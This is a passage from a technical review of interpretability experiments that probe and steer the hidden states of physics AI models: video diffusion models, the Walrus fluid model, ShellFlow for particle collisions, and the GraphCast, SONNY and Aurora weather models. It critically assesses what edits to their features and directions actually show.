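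Jain and Wu also trained the model further on their simulated videos. The error in the objects' three-dimensional paths fell by about 20%, and the probe's average R² for position rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Both improvements are consistent with the model using position, but further training could have caused each independently. The probe's test videos came from the set used for this training, so its higher score may not carry over to new scenes.

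### Why the studies disagree about velocity

The findings on velocity look contradictory. A fourth study, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. It used linear probes on three large diffusion models, Wan 2.1 14B, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0.

| Study | Hidden states given to the probe | Result for velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Average over a clip of one ball | Direction readable, R² up to 0.97 |
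| Esmati and colleagues | Average over a clip of one ball | Initial velocity readable, R² of 0.88 to 0.99 or more |
| Jain and Wu | One object in one time slot | Not readable with a linear probe |
| Kneifl and colleagues | The area around the object, over a clip or in one time slot | Speed and direction readable |

The training objective probably doesn't explain the difference between V-JEPA 2 and Wan. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict hidden parts of a video, while Wan learns to remove noise. But Esmati et al. and Kneifl et al. both found velocity information in diffusion models, which also learn to remove noise, including other versions of Wan.

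The unit of analysis may explain more, as Jain and Wu suggest. An average over a clip can combine an object's positions at the start and end, and the difference between them gives its velocity. Averaging works less well when several objects move at once. In such videos, Joseph and colleagues' linear probes for each object's velocity stayed below an R² of about 0.4. But Kneifl and colleagues could read speed from a single time slot, so the shorter slots can't fully explain Jain and Wu's result.

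The probes are a more likely cause. An R² of −15 means the squared errors were 16 times as large as those from always guessing the average. Any linear probe can do about as well as that guess by setting its weights to zero, so this score points to a failed fit rather than missing information. The multi-layer probes are better evidence that velocity is hard to read, with an average R² of −0.01, although the best reached 0.28. Kneifl and colleagues put all the hidden values on a common scale and penalised large weights, which makes such failures less likely.

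The data also differ. Joseph and colleagues filmed every ball from the same point above the floor, whereas Jain and Wu varied the camera angle. When the angle varies, the same left-to-right motion in the picture can correspond to different horizontal velocities in room coordinates, so a probe needs the camera angle as well as the motion in the picture. The varying angle can't explain poor readings of vertical velocity in a fall. Applying Kneifl and colleagues' probe to Jain and Wu's videos, with velocity measured relative to the camera, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

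Kneifl and colleagues also added a probe's direction to the hidden states during generation, and the ball in the resulting video could roll the opposite way. Unlike the steering of V-JEPA 2, this edit changed the model's own output, so it bears on whether the model uses direction of motion. The reversal shows that the edit can change the sign of the motion, but if the model uses direction as the physics requires, an edit meant to turn the ball by 30° should also turn its path by 30° and leave its speed unchanged.

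## Steering a fluid-simulation model: setting a variable or changing the picture

Researchers who steer fluid models face the same difficulty Kneifl and colleagues faced with the rolling ball. An edit that produces swirls in a predicted flow may have set a physical variable, or may only have made the flow look more like other swirling flows.

### Walrus and shear flow

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data so that other people can adapt it to particular tasks. In physics, researchers hope that a network trained on many kinds of simulation will learn what those simulations have in common. Poseidon-B, in which Liao and Cao edited kinetic energy, is one such model, and *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025) describes another. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on data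 from nineteen kinds of physical system, including plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. Most of that data came from a 15-terabyte collection of simulations that Ohana, McCabe and colleagues describe in *The Well* (2024).

For a two-dimensional flow, Walrus compresses each frame to a grid of 32 × 32 positions. Forty transformer blocks then combine information across space and from earlier frames, and a decoder expands the result back to full size. The network predicts the change from one frame to the next.

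Two studies have examined Walrus's hidden states, mostly on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. The simulated flow obeys

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + ν∇²u,  ∇·u = 0
∂s/∂t + u·∇s = D∇²s

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and s a tracer that marks the fluid like a dye. The viscosity ν is 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number, and the tracer's diffusivity D is ν/Sc, where Sc is the Schmidt number. The tracer doesn't appear in the first line, so it has no effect on the flow.

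### Vortices and vorticity

Vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins at each point:

ω = ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y

A flow can have vorticity without any visible swirl. Suppose the horizontal velocity rises from −1 to 1 across a layer 0.1 wide. The fluid moves in straight lines, but the vorticity in the layer is −20. When such a layer becomes unstable and rolls up into vortices, it gathers vorticity that was already there. In two dimensions, with no outside force and with edges that wrap around, the total squared vorticity, called enstrophy, can only fall:

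d/dt ∫ω² = −2ν∫|∇ω|²

More swirls in the picture therefore don't mean more vorticity. To set the vorticity, an experimenter would have to specify its value at each point, for example as a round vortex with ω = 5 at its centre. The velocity and pressure would have to change to match, and the experimenter would then compare the resulting vorticity with the values requested.

### The difference direction

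Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, steered Walrus as follows:

1. They sorted shear-flow simulations into a group with vortices and a laminar group, in which the fluid moves in smooth, parallel layers.
2. They ran Walrus on segments of these simulations and recorded the hidden states after the last transformer block, just before the decoder.
3. They put the recorded values on a common scale and averaged them within each group.
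4. They subtracted the laminar average from the vortex average. The result, the difference direction, has a separate vector for each frame and each position on the grid.
5. During a new prediction, they added this direction to the hidden states at every position and time step, at a strength α, and then rescaled the hidden states to their original length. A negative α subtracts the direction.

Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed the vortices as the strength rose from 0.3 to 1. Fear and colleagues noticed that this could have a trivial explanation. Walrus predicts changes, so an edit that pushed those changes towards zero would preserve the parallel flow the simulation started with. They therefore added the direction to a laminar flow. This produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation at strengths of 0.1 to 0.4, and well-formed vortices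 at 0.4 to 0.5.

Fear and colleagues found a direction for speed by comparing the same simulations at two frame rates, one using every frame and the other every second frame. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. This comparison is the cleanest of their contrasts because both groups contain the same flows. The groups also differ in speed by a known factor of two, but they don't report how much faster the steered flow ran.

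For diffusion, Fear and colleagues compared flows with the same Reynolds number but different Schmidt numbers, with a tracer diffusivity of 0.0001 in one group and 0.000002 in the other. Adding the resulting direction blurred the boundary between the dyed and undyed fluid, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. But adding it also smoothed the velocity and enlarged the regions of low pressure. Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign, but they are evidence against a edit specific to diffusivity, which appears only in the tracer's equation. Changing it should leave the velocity and pressure unchanged. The edit therefore did not set the tracer's diffusivity alone, and it may have made every field smoother.

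### Transfer to other systems

Fear and colleagues then applied the shear-flow directions to three other systems. They usually averaged the direction over all positions first, so they added the same vector at every position. The following table gives the results for the averaged directions at strengths of 0.1 and −0.1.

| System | Direction | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
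| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection appears earlier and grows larger | Less convection |
| Compressible gas | Vortex | More and larger rotating features, especially at shock fronts | Fewer and smaller rotating features |
| Compressible gas | Speed | Shock fronts move faster | Shock fronts move more slowly |
| Two reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turn into spirals | None described |

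The last result surprised Fear and colleagues most. The simulation follows the concentrations of two chemicals that react and diffuse (the Gray–Scott model), so it has no moving fluid to form vortices. The researchers suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling" that applies across different kinds of physics.

The chemical result has a less striking possible explanation, however. According to Fear and colleagues, this system produces moving spots, stationary spots, spirals or mazes, depending on its parameters. If Walrus's training data included spirals from the same system, the edit may have pushed the model from one learned pattern to another, which would not require a general concept of rotation.

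### A general concept or a spatial pattern?

The direction may instead carry a spatial pattern that the decoder turns into a picture of vortices. Fear and colleagues edited the last block, so no other block could respond to the edit within the same time step. Liao and Cao found in Poseidon-B that edits near the output can easily change quantities that are weighted sums of the output, whether or not the model uses those quantities earlier in the network.

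The results of Fear and colleagues support this explanation for the full direction, which has a separate vector at each position. In a laminar flow, adding and subtracting it changed the pressure in opposite ways. They point out that less vorticity should flatten the pressure field, not invert it. A stored pattern would explain the inversion. If the direction adds a row of vortices in the shape of a wave, cos kx, then subtracting it adds −cos kx, which is the same wave shifted by half a wavelength. The vortices then appear where the gaps were. Pressure is low at the centre of a vortex and high between neighbours, so the shift swaps the high and low pressure zones. In the fluid heated from below, both adding and subtracting the full direction increased convection, again with inverted pressure zones.

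The averaged direction is harder to explain this way, because it contains no map of where vortices belong. In shear flow it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a strength of 0.7, and subtracting it no longer inverted the pressure. Fear and colleagues found that it generally gave more natural results.

The vortex direction might still represent something other than rotation. Vortices take time to form, so the flows in the vortex group may be further developed than those in the laminar group. The vortex direction made convection appear earlier, similar to the speed direction's effect on shear flow, and the speed direction created rotating features along a shock front in the gas. Measuring the angle between the two directions would show how much they have in common.

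The choice of simulations could also have confounded the vortex direction. The vortex and laminar groups both include all four Reynolds numbers, from 10,000 to 500,000. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, Fear and colleagues list flows with Schmidt numbers of 0.5 and 2 as vortex flows and one with a Schmidt number of 1 as laminar. The Schmidt number affects only the tracer, so these flows must differ in how they began. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald explain in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (2026) that the simulations start with shear layers that differ in number, position and width. The direction may therefore encode some of these differences as well as the presence of vortices.

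Fear and colleagues also found that flows far from forming vortices needed a high steering strength, which left the vertical velocity and pressure "completely distorted and unphysical". The rescaling step may contribute to this. If the added vector is as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, restoring the original length shrinks the original hidden state's contribution to 71% of its size. If the added vector is a tenth as long, that contribution shrinks by only 0.5%.

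They describe the physical realism of the steered flows as an open problem. Their evidence that all the fields change consistently comes from looking at pictures, and they report no comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because shear layers are unstable, so almost any disturbance might grow into vortices once Walrus takes its own altered predictions as input. Random disturbances would not explain why subtracting the direction removes vortices, but a general change in how quickly disturbances grow could explain both effects.

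### Measurements that would decide it

Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus adds a realistic disturbance and then simulates its natural growth, simulates a modified but consistent version of the physics, or merely changes the appearance of the output. Four measurements would help to distinguish these possibilities:

1. **Divergence.** Steering should leave ∇·u at zero everywhere, because the simulated shear flow is incompressible.
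2. **Energy.** Without an outside force, kinetic energy should fall at a rate equal to the viscosity times the enstrophy. Fear and colleagues add their direction at every time step, so the edit could act like an invisible spoon that keeps stirring the fluid.
3. **Continuation.** The experimenter could stop steering once a vortex has begun to form, then give the same frame to Walrus and to a conventional simulator. If the two continue in the same way, the edit has supplied a disturbance and Walrus has simulated its growth.
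4. **Implied parameters.** The experimenter could estimate D from the steered tracer, using the second of the flow equations, and run a real simulation with that value. For the two chemicals, the reaction rates could be estimated in the same way. If Walrus is simulating modified but consistent physics, one set of rates should fit the whole picture.

The experimenter should make the same measurements with Walrus steered along random directions and with no steering, because the model makes errors even when it isn't steered. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared its predictions for a single time step with the simulation. The predicted flow had too little energy at middle scales and too much at small scales, but these errors were invisible to the eye, so a steered flow could also look right and be wrong.

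### Steering to a stated value

Researchers have already made such measurements in particle physics. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered ShellFlow, a network that generates the particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It doesn't predict motion over time, so it isn't a dynamics model. Some collisions produce a Z boson, which can decay into two muons. Physicists calculate the boson's mass, about 91 GeV, from the muons' energies and directions.

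Urquía-Calderón and colleagues used gradients to find a direction that changed this mass but had little effect on lighter muon pairs. The gradients also predicted how the mass M should depend on the strength:

M(α) = M(0)e^(0.122α)

The unsteered network gave a mass of 90.6 GeV, so a strength of 1 should give about 102 GeV. As the strength went from −3 to 3, the measured mass rose from 62 to 131 GeV and stayed within 5% of the prediction. Random vectors of the same length, tested at strengths of up to 2, left the mass between 89 and 92 GeV. As a side effect, the steered masses were more spread out than the formula implied.

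Small edits along a direction chosen from gradients are bound to move the mass, so this success alone doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. An ablation gives some evidence that it does. Replacing the component along the direction with its average broadened the mass peak by about 18%, compared with 1% to 4% for random directions. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues had first tried differences between average hidden states, the method that Fear and colleagues used on Walrus, but those directions changed the output in a way that made no physical sense.

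A second example comes from fluids. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices form behind it in a regular rhythm, and a trained network can predict their shapes correctly but gradually fall out of step. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to shift the rhythm by a stated number of frames without retraining the network. They looked for pairs of features, z₁ and z₂, that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, as the spring's position and momentum do. They then rotated each pair by an angle φ:

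z₁′ = z₁ cos φ − z₂ sin φ,  z₂′ = z₁ sin φ + z₂ cos φ

This changes the phase without changing the amplitude, and φ can vary smoothly over time. Scaling the features, adding constants to them or fixing their values either did nothing or made the predictions much worse. A constant shift fails for the same reason a fixed steering vector failed on the spring.

Hu and colleagues' rotations reduced the squared error by 26.1% with sparse autoencoder features, 16.0% with principal components (the directions along which the hidden states vary most), and 4.1% with the original hidden units. Most of the error remained in all three cases. Because an optimiser chose the angles to match the target flow, the result shows that the rhythm can be adjusted through these features, but not that the network normally controls it through them.

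### Searching Walrus for enstrophy

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because a network encodes more quantities than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites a hidden state h as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

where each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and each z is that feature's activation. The vector b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the activations at zero, so that each hidden state is a sum of only a few features. The number of features is usually several times the number of hidden units.

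Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle block of Walrus, using 112 shear-flow simulations. The autoencoder turned 2,816 numbers at each position into 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at once. To find features with a physical meaning, they chose one simulation and added up each feature's activation over the whole grid at every time step. They then compared these totals with the enstrophy using a rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall in the same order.

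The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set a significance threshold of 0.30 by shuffling the enstrophy values among the time steps. About 10% of the features exceeded it (a figure caption gives 6%), so the researchers concluded that correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify the features that matter.

So many features could have passed because enstrophy falls steadily. In a flow that obeys the equations above, enstrophy drops at every time step, so ranking the time steps by enstrophy puts them in reverse order of time. A correlation of 0.85 then means only that the feature tends to fade as the simulation goes on. A feature that tracks the blurring of the tracer could score just as well. Shuffling removes the trend in time, so almost any steadily changing feature can beat the threshold it gives. A better test would compare different simulations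 at the same time step, or compare the feature's activation with the enstrophy at each position within a single frame.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where the features were active. At time step 15, early in the run, several features had similar roles in two simulations with different Reynolds and Schmidt numbers. Feature 8245, for example, was active in the same kind of fluid layer in both. At later time steps the roles were no longer similar, and a feature's behaviour could change completely from one time step to the next. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no coherent pattern.

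They caution that this instability may come from the autoencoder, the choice of block or the ranking method rather than from Walrus itself. The result therefore doesn't contradict Fear and colleagues, who edited a different block and used a direction instead of a feature. But it weakens the case that Walrus has a stable internal variable for rotation, because a search designed to find one in the simplest flow did not find it.

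### Editing the hidden state, not the reconstruction

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not edit any features, so their study can't show whether Walrus uses them. An experimenter who wanted to remove feature k could do so in two ways. One is to set its activation to zero and give the network the autoencoder's reconstruction. The other is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original hidden state:

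h′ = h − zₖdₖ

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) recommends the second method, which subtracts the feature from the original hidden state. The first method removes the feature from the autoencoder's reconstruction. This also discards the reconstruction error ε, so the network's output may change even if the experimenter removes no feature. Suppose a network outputs the sum of two hidden units with values 1.0 and 0.5, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 0.9 and 0.4. Using the reconstruction lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.3 before any edit. If feature k contributes 0.2 to the first unit, subtracting it from the original hidden state gives 1.3, a drop of 0.2, which is the feature's true effect. Removing it from the reconstruction gives 1.1, a drop of 0.4, so the effect appears twice as large.

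Patil and colleagues applied this method to small networks that each solve a single equation. Because the edited layer feeds a linear output, the edit changes the output at each place by the feature's activation there multiplied by a constant. A map of the edit's effect must therefore have the same shape as a map of the activation, so it adds no independent evidence about what the feature does.

In Walrus, by contrast, many nonlinear blocks come after the layer that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied. Subtracting their best enstrophy feature at that layer and measuring the enstrophy of the predicted flow would be an informative test, because the activation map does not determine the result. The experimenter would also need to subtract, as controls, other features of similar size that show the same trend in time but are not particularly related to enstrophy.

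## Weather models: storm features that can be found, edited and checked against records

Other researchers have edited features in DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, and compared the resulting forecasts with records of the actual weather. These features are similar to the ones Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found in Walrus but did not edit.

### GraphCast and the weather record

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights. It receives the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. Each state includes surface values such as sea-level pressure, as well as wind, temperature, humidity and the heights of up to 37 pressure levels, at points a quarter of a degree apart. For a longer forecast, GraphCast takes its own predictions as input. It learned from about forty years of ERA5, a record that combines observations with a conventional weather model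 to estimate past states of the whole atmosphere.

GraphCast works internally on a mesh of points, or nodes, spread over the globe. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Six rounds of splitting every triangle into four give 40,962 nodes. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, so the original 12 nodes have very long links as well as short ones, while the three-quarters of nodes added last have only the shortest. Each node holds 512 numbers, and each of 16 layers updates them using messages from linked nodes.

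An experimenter can change the energy of a simulated spring and rerun the simulation to see what the network should have predicted. Researchers can't rerun real weather this way, for example with a stronger Hurricane Ida in August 2021. They can use weather records to check whether editing a storm feature brings a forecast closer to what happened, but not whether the forecast responded to the edit as the real atmosphere would have. To judge the response, they can check the edited forecast against physical laws that hold in any weather, or make the same change in a conventional simulation.

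### Finding a cyclone feature

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's hidden states after layer 8. The autoencoder they examined most closely represents each node's 512 numbers as a sum of at most 32 of its 4,096 features.

Many features followed the time of day or the season, and others resembled rain belts or rain forests. Two rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation. The season could explain much of that correlation, because sea ice follows a yearly cycle and GraphCast receives the time of year. Comparing the same date in years with much and little ice would help to separate the effect of the ice from that of the season.

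An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast model with random weights also had features with daily and yearly rhythms, but its most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe instead of weather patterns.

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, the researchers used maps on which people had outlined past storms, and fitted a separate probe to each feature. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cyclone nodes it detects. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single hidden unit scored 0.01. A single unit is an easy baseline to beat because the autoencoder combines all 512 units, so a linear probe on all 512 would be a fairer comparison.

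The other kinds of weather gave weaker results. For atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), a single hidden unit already scored 0.30. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, measures a river's strength from wind and humidity. GraphCast receives both, so a unit that tracks moisture could detect many rivers. No feature matched blocking, in which a weather system stalls for days.

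### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette point out that a feature that is active in cyclones might respond only to strong rotation, so they edited feature 3243 to see what it does. At every node and time step, they multiplied its activation by 1 + γ and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder could not reproduce. They ran ten-day GraphCast forecasts from 28 August 2021, when Ida was about to intensify rapidly, with values of γ between −0.5 and 0.5.

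Raising the activation gave faster winds and a lower central pressure, and reducing it gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and weakened over land at every setting except the highest, γ = 0.5, where it grew without limit. Repeating the edit probably contributed to this growth, because a stronger predicted storm activates the feature more at the next step, and the edit then multiplies that larger activation. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

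They next checked whether wind and pressure had changed together. Air that circles a cyclone's centre at speed v and distance r approximately obeys

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

where Z is the height of a pressure level, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure field, and the right side is what the circling air needs to stay in balance. For example, 50 km from the centre of a storm at 28° north, raising the wind from 40 to 50 metres per second requires a pressure slope about 54% steeper. An edit that merely added faster winds to the map would break this relation.

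For moderate values of γ, the wind calculated from the predicted pressure stayed close to the predicted wind. The forecasts also largely conserved mass and kept the heights of pressure levels consistent with the temperature between them. These checks are much stronger evidence of a consistent edit than Fear and colleagues' visual inspection of Walrus.

GraphCast's later layers may have restored the balance themselves, which MacMillan and Ouellette call self-repair. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They trained a linear map for each layer to convert its hidden states into the form the decoder expects, so they could read a forecast from every depth. In GraphCast and two other weather models, large-scale winds and pressures were close to a related balance at every depth, while small-scale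 ones came closer with each additional block. If later layers balance whatever reaches them, edits to many other directions would also produce balanced storms. MacMillan and Ouellette did not test this with edits of the same size in random directions.

The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast depends on the feature and changes in the expected direction when the feature is edited. It can't show that the size of the change is right, because no law specifies how much a 10% increase in the activation should strengthen a storm.

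### Position, intensity and pressure structure

A cyclone has a position, an extent and an intensity, and a single feature might combine them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured three things for each feature:

- **Position:** how well the nodes where it is active overlap the area of strong wind.
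- **Intensity:** how closely its peak activation matches the storm's greatest drop in pressure, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Pressure structure:** whether it is most active where the pressure is lowest.

The position score also reflects storm size, which was not measured separately. The reported reach of the strong winds defines the area used in the score, so a feature has to match both the place and the extent of a storm to score well.

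The effective number of features, 1/Σp², measures how widely an attribute is spread across features, where p is each feature's share of the total score. It is 1 if one feature has the whole score and 10 if ten features share it equally. At layer 8, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. One feature stood out for position, with a typical F1 of 0.51 against 0.20 for the next best, and it also matched pressure structure well. The overlap between position and pressure structure was concentrated in about four features.

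GraphCast's features therefore don't separate position from pressure structure. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a cyclone's lowest pressure is near its centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the overlap comes from the storms, from GraphCast and from the autoencoder.

The figure of 703 for intensity is harder to interpret. A feature qualified if its typical mismatch with the pressure drop was smaller than that of a feature that is never active. Typical intensity was about 0.25 on the rescaled measure, so a feature whose activation stayed near 0.25 in both weak and strong storms would qualify without tracking intensity. Correlating activation with the pressure drop across storms would be a better test.

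Liu and colleagues also trained five autoencoders at every layer, each from a different random starting point. Across the five at layer 8, the best position score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and the top feature's margin over the second-best ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The choice of "the cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on chance, and editing that feature may change only part of what GraphCast encodes about a storm.

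From layer 8 onwards, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. This makes sense because GraphCast predicts six hours ahead, but it makes the edit to Ida harder to interpret. MacMillan and Ouellette edited layer 8, where GraphCast may already have formed part of its prediction. Beylich and colleagues found that even with all 16 layers bypassed, the predicted change in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in the full forecast. The edit may therefore have altered a partly formed forecast rather than a quantity GraphCast uses to calculate how the storm develops. Repeating the edit in an earlier layer, at a single time step, would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

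Liu and colleagues made no edits, and they describe their results as showing "correspondence rather than use".

### Amplifying convection and rotation

GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly cyclones intensify. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tried to correct this with two features from MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder. They labelled one "convection" because it is active where air rises unusually strongly, and the other "low-level vorticity" because it is active where air near the surface rotates strongly. Gu and Last acknowledge that these labels describe correlations.

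Their edit changes only the part of an activation f that exceeds its normal level on days without storms:

f′ = f + (α − 1) max(f − f_normal, 0)

If the normal level is 1 and the storm raises it to 3, a scaling factor of α = 2 gives 5, and α = 0 returns it to 1. They applied the edit within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position at every step of a four-day forecast, for seven cyclones that intensified rapidly.

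Returning the convection feature to its normal level reduced the predicted fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Both changes are in the right direction, and this result doesn't depend on using the record to choose the edit's strength.

Amplifying the features brought the central pressure closer to ERA5. At each storm's best scaling factor, the convection feature reduced the error by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%, and the vorticity feature by 15% to 71%, with a median of 42%. But Gu and Last could identify the best factor only by comparing the forecasts with ERA5. The factors they tried included 1, which changes nothing, so the best factor could never do worse than no edit. Even an edit that moved the pressure up or down arbitrarily could seem to help if the experimenter chose its strength this way.

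They therefore also chose each storm's factor from the other six storms. The following table gives the central pressure error in hPa. The last column gives the error after a simple statistical correction that adds the average error of the other six forecasts.

| Storm | No edit | Convection, best factor | Convection, factor from other storms | Vorticity, best factor | Vorticity, factor from other storms | Statistical correction |
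|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
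| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Without hindsight, the convection edit loses most of its benefit. It still improves the forecasts for five storms, most of them slightly, but makes those for Haishen and Haiyan much worse. In a separate test on five Southern Hemisphere storms, Gu and Last doubled a group of three convection features. The error fell by 5% to 70% in four storms and rose by 9% in the fifth.

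Choosing the vorticity factor in hindsight hardly affects the result, because a factor of 3, the largest tested, was best for six of the seven storms. However, GraphCast had underestimated the intensification of all seven, so any edit that lowers the central pressure by a suitable amount would reduce the error. The statistical correction did slightly better on the median storm without using the network's internals. The improvement therefore shows that the feature can deepen a storm, but not that GraphCast's forecasts were wrong because it gave rotation too little weight. Testing the same factor on storms that GraphCast predicts correctly or makes too strong would help to show whether the edit corrects such a fault or simply deepens any storm.

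Gu and Last point out that their edit changes the whole forecast, while the statistical correction changes only the reported pressure. This would be an advantage if the rest of the edited storm were also more accurate, but they measured the accuracy of only the central pressure.

As their main control, Gu and Last edited other features that are active about as often around the world, and this changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. The comparison is weak because inside the storms the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection group, so the edit had almost nothing to scale. They also ran a better control, using random directions with the same size of edit, but only for the group of three convection features and not for the two single features in the table.

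The ERA5 record is also inaccurate for these storms. Its grid is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's centre, and its lowest pressures were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast that matches ERA5 may therefore not match the real storm, and an edit that seems to make a storm too deep, as the convection edit did for Haishen, could have brought the forecast closer to the truth.

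### Features tied to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features are tied to positions on its mesh instead of to the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette first found these features and left open whether they help or harm the forecast. To identify them, Gu and Last shifted the weather in the input east or west by between 45° and 270°. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, but six features stayed at the same nodes.

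Setting one of the six to zero increased the error in the two-day forecast of the 500 hPa height by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature active over a similar area had almost no effect. Many of the other mesh features had smaller effects than the first. GraphCast's accuracy can thus depend on a feature with no conventional physical meaning. Removing a vorticity feature barely changed the global error but had a strong effect within a storm, so a global score can understate the importance of a feature that matters in one place.

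The structure of the mesh may explain these features. Nodes with long links receive different messages than nodes without them, and later layers may need to distinguish the two kinds of node. Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might help carry local information around the globe. In a preliminary test, however, removing one of them hardly altered the effects of the vorticity edit.

Some of the harm may also come from setting the feature to zero instead of to its average at each node, as with Jain and Wu's removal of position directions from a video model. This concern applies especially to a mesh feature, whose value may hardly change with the weather.

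### Heatwaves and air pollution

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) edited a heatwave feature in SONNY, a weather transformer with 20.5 million weights. Adding the feature's direction during the European heatwave of June 2019 raised the predicted temperature averaged over Europe by up to 1.42 K, with increases of more than 3 K in places. The edit also changed the height of the 500 hPa level and lowered surface pressure.

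The temperature rose in almost exact proportion to the strength of the edit, which Cheon takes as a sign that the feature encodes the intensity of a heatwave. But Cheon made the edit in the last full-width transformer block, and a nearly linear output stage would respond in the same proportional way to an edit along almost any direction. The changes in height and pressure could provide a stricter test. If the air between the 1000 and 500 hPa levels warms by 1 K, the distance between those levels must grow by about 20 metres. Cheon checked that the fields changed in plausible directions, but not whether the amounts agreed. The paper's abstract also describes a typhoon feature as confirmed by steering, but all the reported steering results are for the heatwave feature.

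Aurora, Microsoft's 1.3-billion-weight model, has versions for weather and air pollution. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) found that the main direction of variation in a small weather version separated winter from summer, but stormy and calm days overlapped. This is consistent with GraphCast's cyclone feature, because a network can encode storms along a direction that accounts for little of the variation. Their sample had only 17 stormy days, and they edited the model's input, not its hidden states.

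In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues edited hidden states in the pollution version by removing the ten sparse autoencoder features that accounted for the largest share of the hidden state at some location. Removing the top feature changed surface ozone by 0.84 parts per billion on average, and by up to 24 in single grid cells. Nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants also changed, in patterns that resembled large-scale winds more than chemistry. The forecast depends on the feature, but Hu and colleagues could not match it to a chemical process. Removing features chosen for their size is also likely to disturb many outputs. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which also used causal tests, argues that researchers need methods for describing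 information spread across a network, not only for locating it.

The expected result was clearer for Hu and colleagues' edits to the model's input, because adding nitrogen oxides to the air should quickly destroy ozone in many places. When they added 5 parts per billion everywhere, predicted ozone fell in 89% of surface cells within twelve hours, in some places to impossible negative values. After three days, median predicted ozone had risen slightly above its level in the unedited forecast. Hu and colleagues could not say whether this later rise was plausible chemistry, and they compared it only with Aurora's unedited forecast. Weather records can't provide a comparison for this change, but a conventional chemistry model could provide one by simulating it.
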